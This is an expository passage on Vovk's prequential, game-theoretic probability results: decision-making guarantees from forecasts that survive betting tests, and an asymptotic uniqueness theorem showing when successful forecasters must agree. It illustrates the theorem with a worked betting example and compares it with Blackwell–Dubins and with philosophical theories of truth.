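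Forecasts that survive the testing are useful for decisions. Suppose a decision maker makes 10,000 decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next seven days of weather, and always chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under the current forecast. Vovk proves that, for any rival way of deciding, either her total loss exceeds the rival's by less than 2√(KN ln(1/ε)), or a betting strategy multiplies Sceptic's capital by at least 1/ε. Here K is the number of days ahead and N the number of decisions. With ε = 0.01, the margin is about 1,136, or 0.11 per decision. If only the next day's weather mattered, the margin would be about 429.

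This guarantee covers far more rivals than a regret bound, which limits the comparison to a panel. The rival may even have private information, because if he uses it to do much better than the decision maker, he gives Sceptic a way to bet against the forecasts and discredit them. But the guarantee doesn't protect the decision maker once the forecasts fail. Vovk also assumes that her decisions affect neither the forecasts nor the outcomes, which excludes opponents such as tit-for-tat.

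The decisions must also not all depend on the same distant event. Suppose she predicts every day whether it will rain on the last day of the run, and the chance of rain is 40%. Her best choice is always "dry", but if it does rain, she is wrong every time and a rival who always says "rain" is right every time. Vovk shows that a margin of order √(KN) is unavoidable.

### When successful forecasters must agree

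If forecasters could keep disagreeing and all survive testing, the prequential view would have no substitute for a true probability. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves that if two forecasters each announce a distribution over the infinite future in every round, either their forecasts converge or Sceptic has a strategy for becoming infinitely rich against at least one of them. Dawid proved a version for forecasts of the next outcome in 1984 and called it Jeffreys's law, after what he admitted was a distorted reading of the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

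Suppose that two forecasters predict the next day's weather, and one always gives rain a 30% chance and the other 40%. Sceptic opens an account for betting against each of them, with 1 unit of capital in each. In both accounts he bets as if the chance of rain were 34.8%. He gets this figure by taking the geometric mean of the forecasters' two probabilities for rain, doing the same for dry weather, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each day, each account is multiplied by Sceptic's probability for the weather that occurred, divided by that forecaster's probability for it.

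| | Against the 30% forecaster | Against the 40% forecaster | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | × 1.161 | × 0.871 | × 1.011 |
| Dry | × 0.931 | × 1.086 | × 1.011 |

The product of the two accounts grows by 1.1% a day whatever the weather. After 1,000 days it is about 64,000, so at least one account holds about 250 or more. In general, the sum of the logarithms of the two accounts is at least the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts. A difference of half a percentage point adds only 0.000025 a day to this lower bound, so forecasts can differ by that much for centuries before either account has to grow large.

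For forecasts of the infinite future, Sceptic waits until the two distributions differ substantially over some number of days, makes the same kind of bet on all those days together, and repeats this whenever they differ again. The method gives no rate, which Vovk calls its main weakness.

The result improves on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They showed that if the second of two distributions gives positive probability to every event that the first does, their forecasts converge with probability 1 under the first. Vovk points out that for a Bayesian this is only a claim about what the first forecaster believes, and that it doesn't apply if each forecaster allows for some one-in-a-million event that the other rules out. His theorem needs no such condition, because it concerns the forecasts and outcomes that occur.

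Vovk relates the theorem to two philosophical theories of truth. Under the first, a forecast is true if it agrees with reality, and under the second, truth is what opinions converge to. If agreeing with reality means surviving the bets, then forecasts that are true under the first theory are also true under the second. In this limited sense, the surviving forecasts can take the place of a true distribution.

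The sense is limited because Sceptic sees both forecasters' numbers. In Dawid's example of rain every other day, Sceptic can use the numbers of the forecaster who is always right to bet against the one who always says 50%, doubling his money every day. Without the better forecaster, the one who always says 50% would have kept passing calibration tests. The theorem therefore implies that successful forecasters agree with rivals whose forecasts Sceptic can see, but it doesn't determine what a better-informed rival would have forecast.

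It also requires that everyone eventually learns the outcomes. Vovk extends the theory to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that evidence need never be certain. In this version, bettors gain or lose only when the forecasts change, and no ticket has to pay out. Two forecasters who never change their forecasts can then disagree completely forever, and Sceptic cannot win anything from either.
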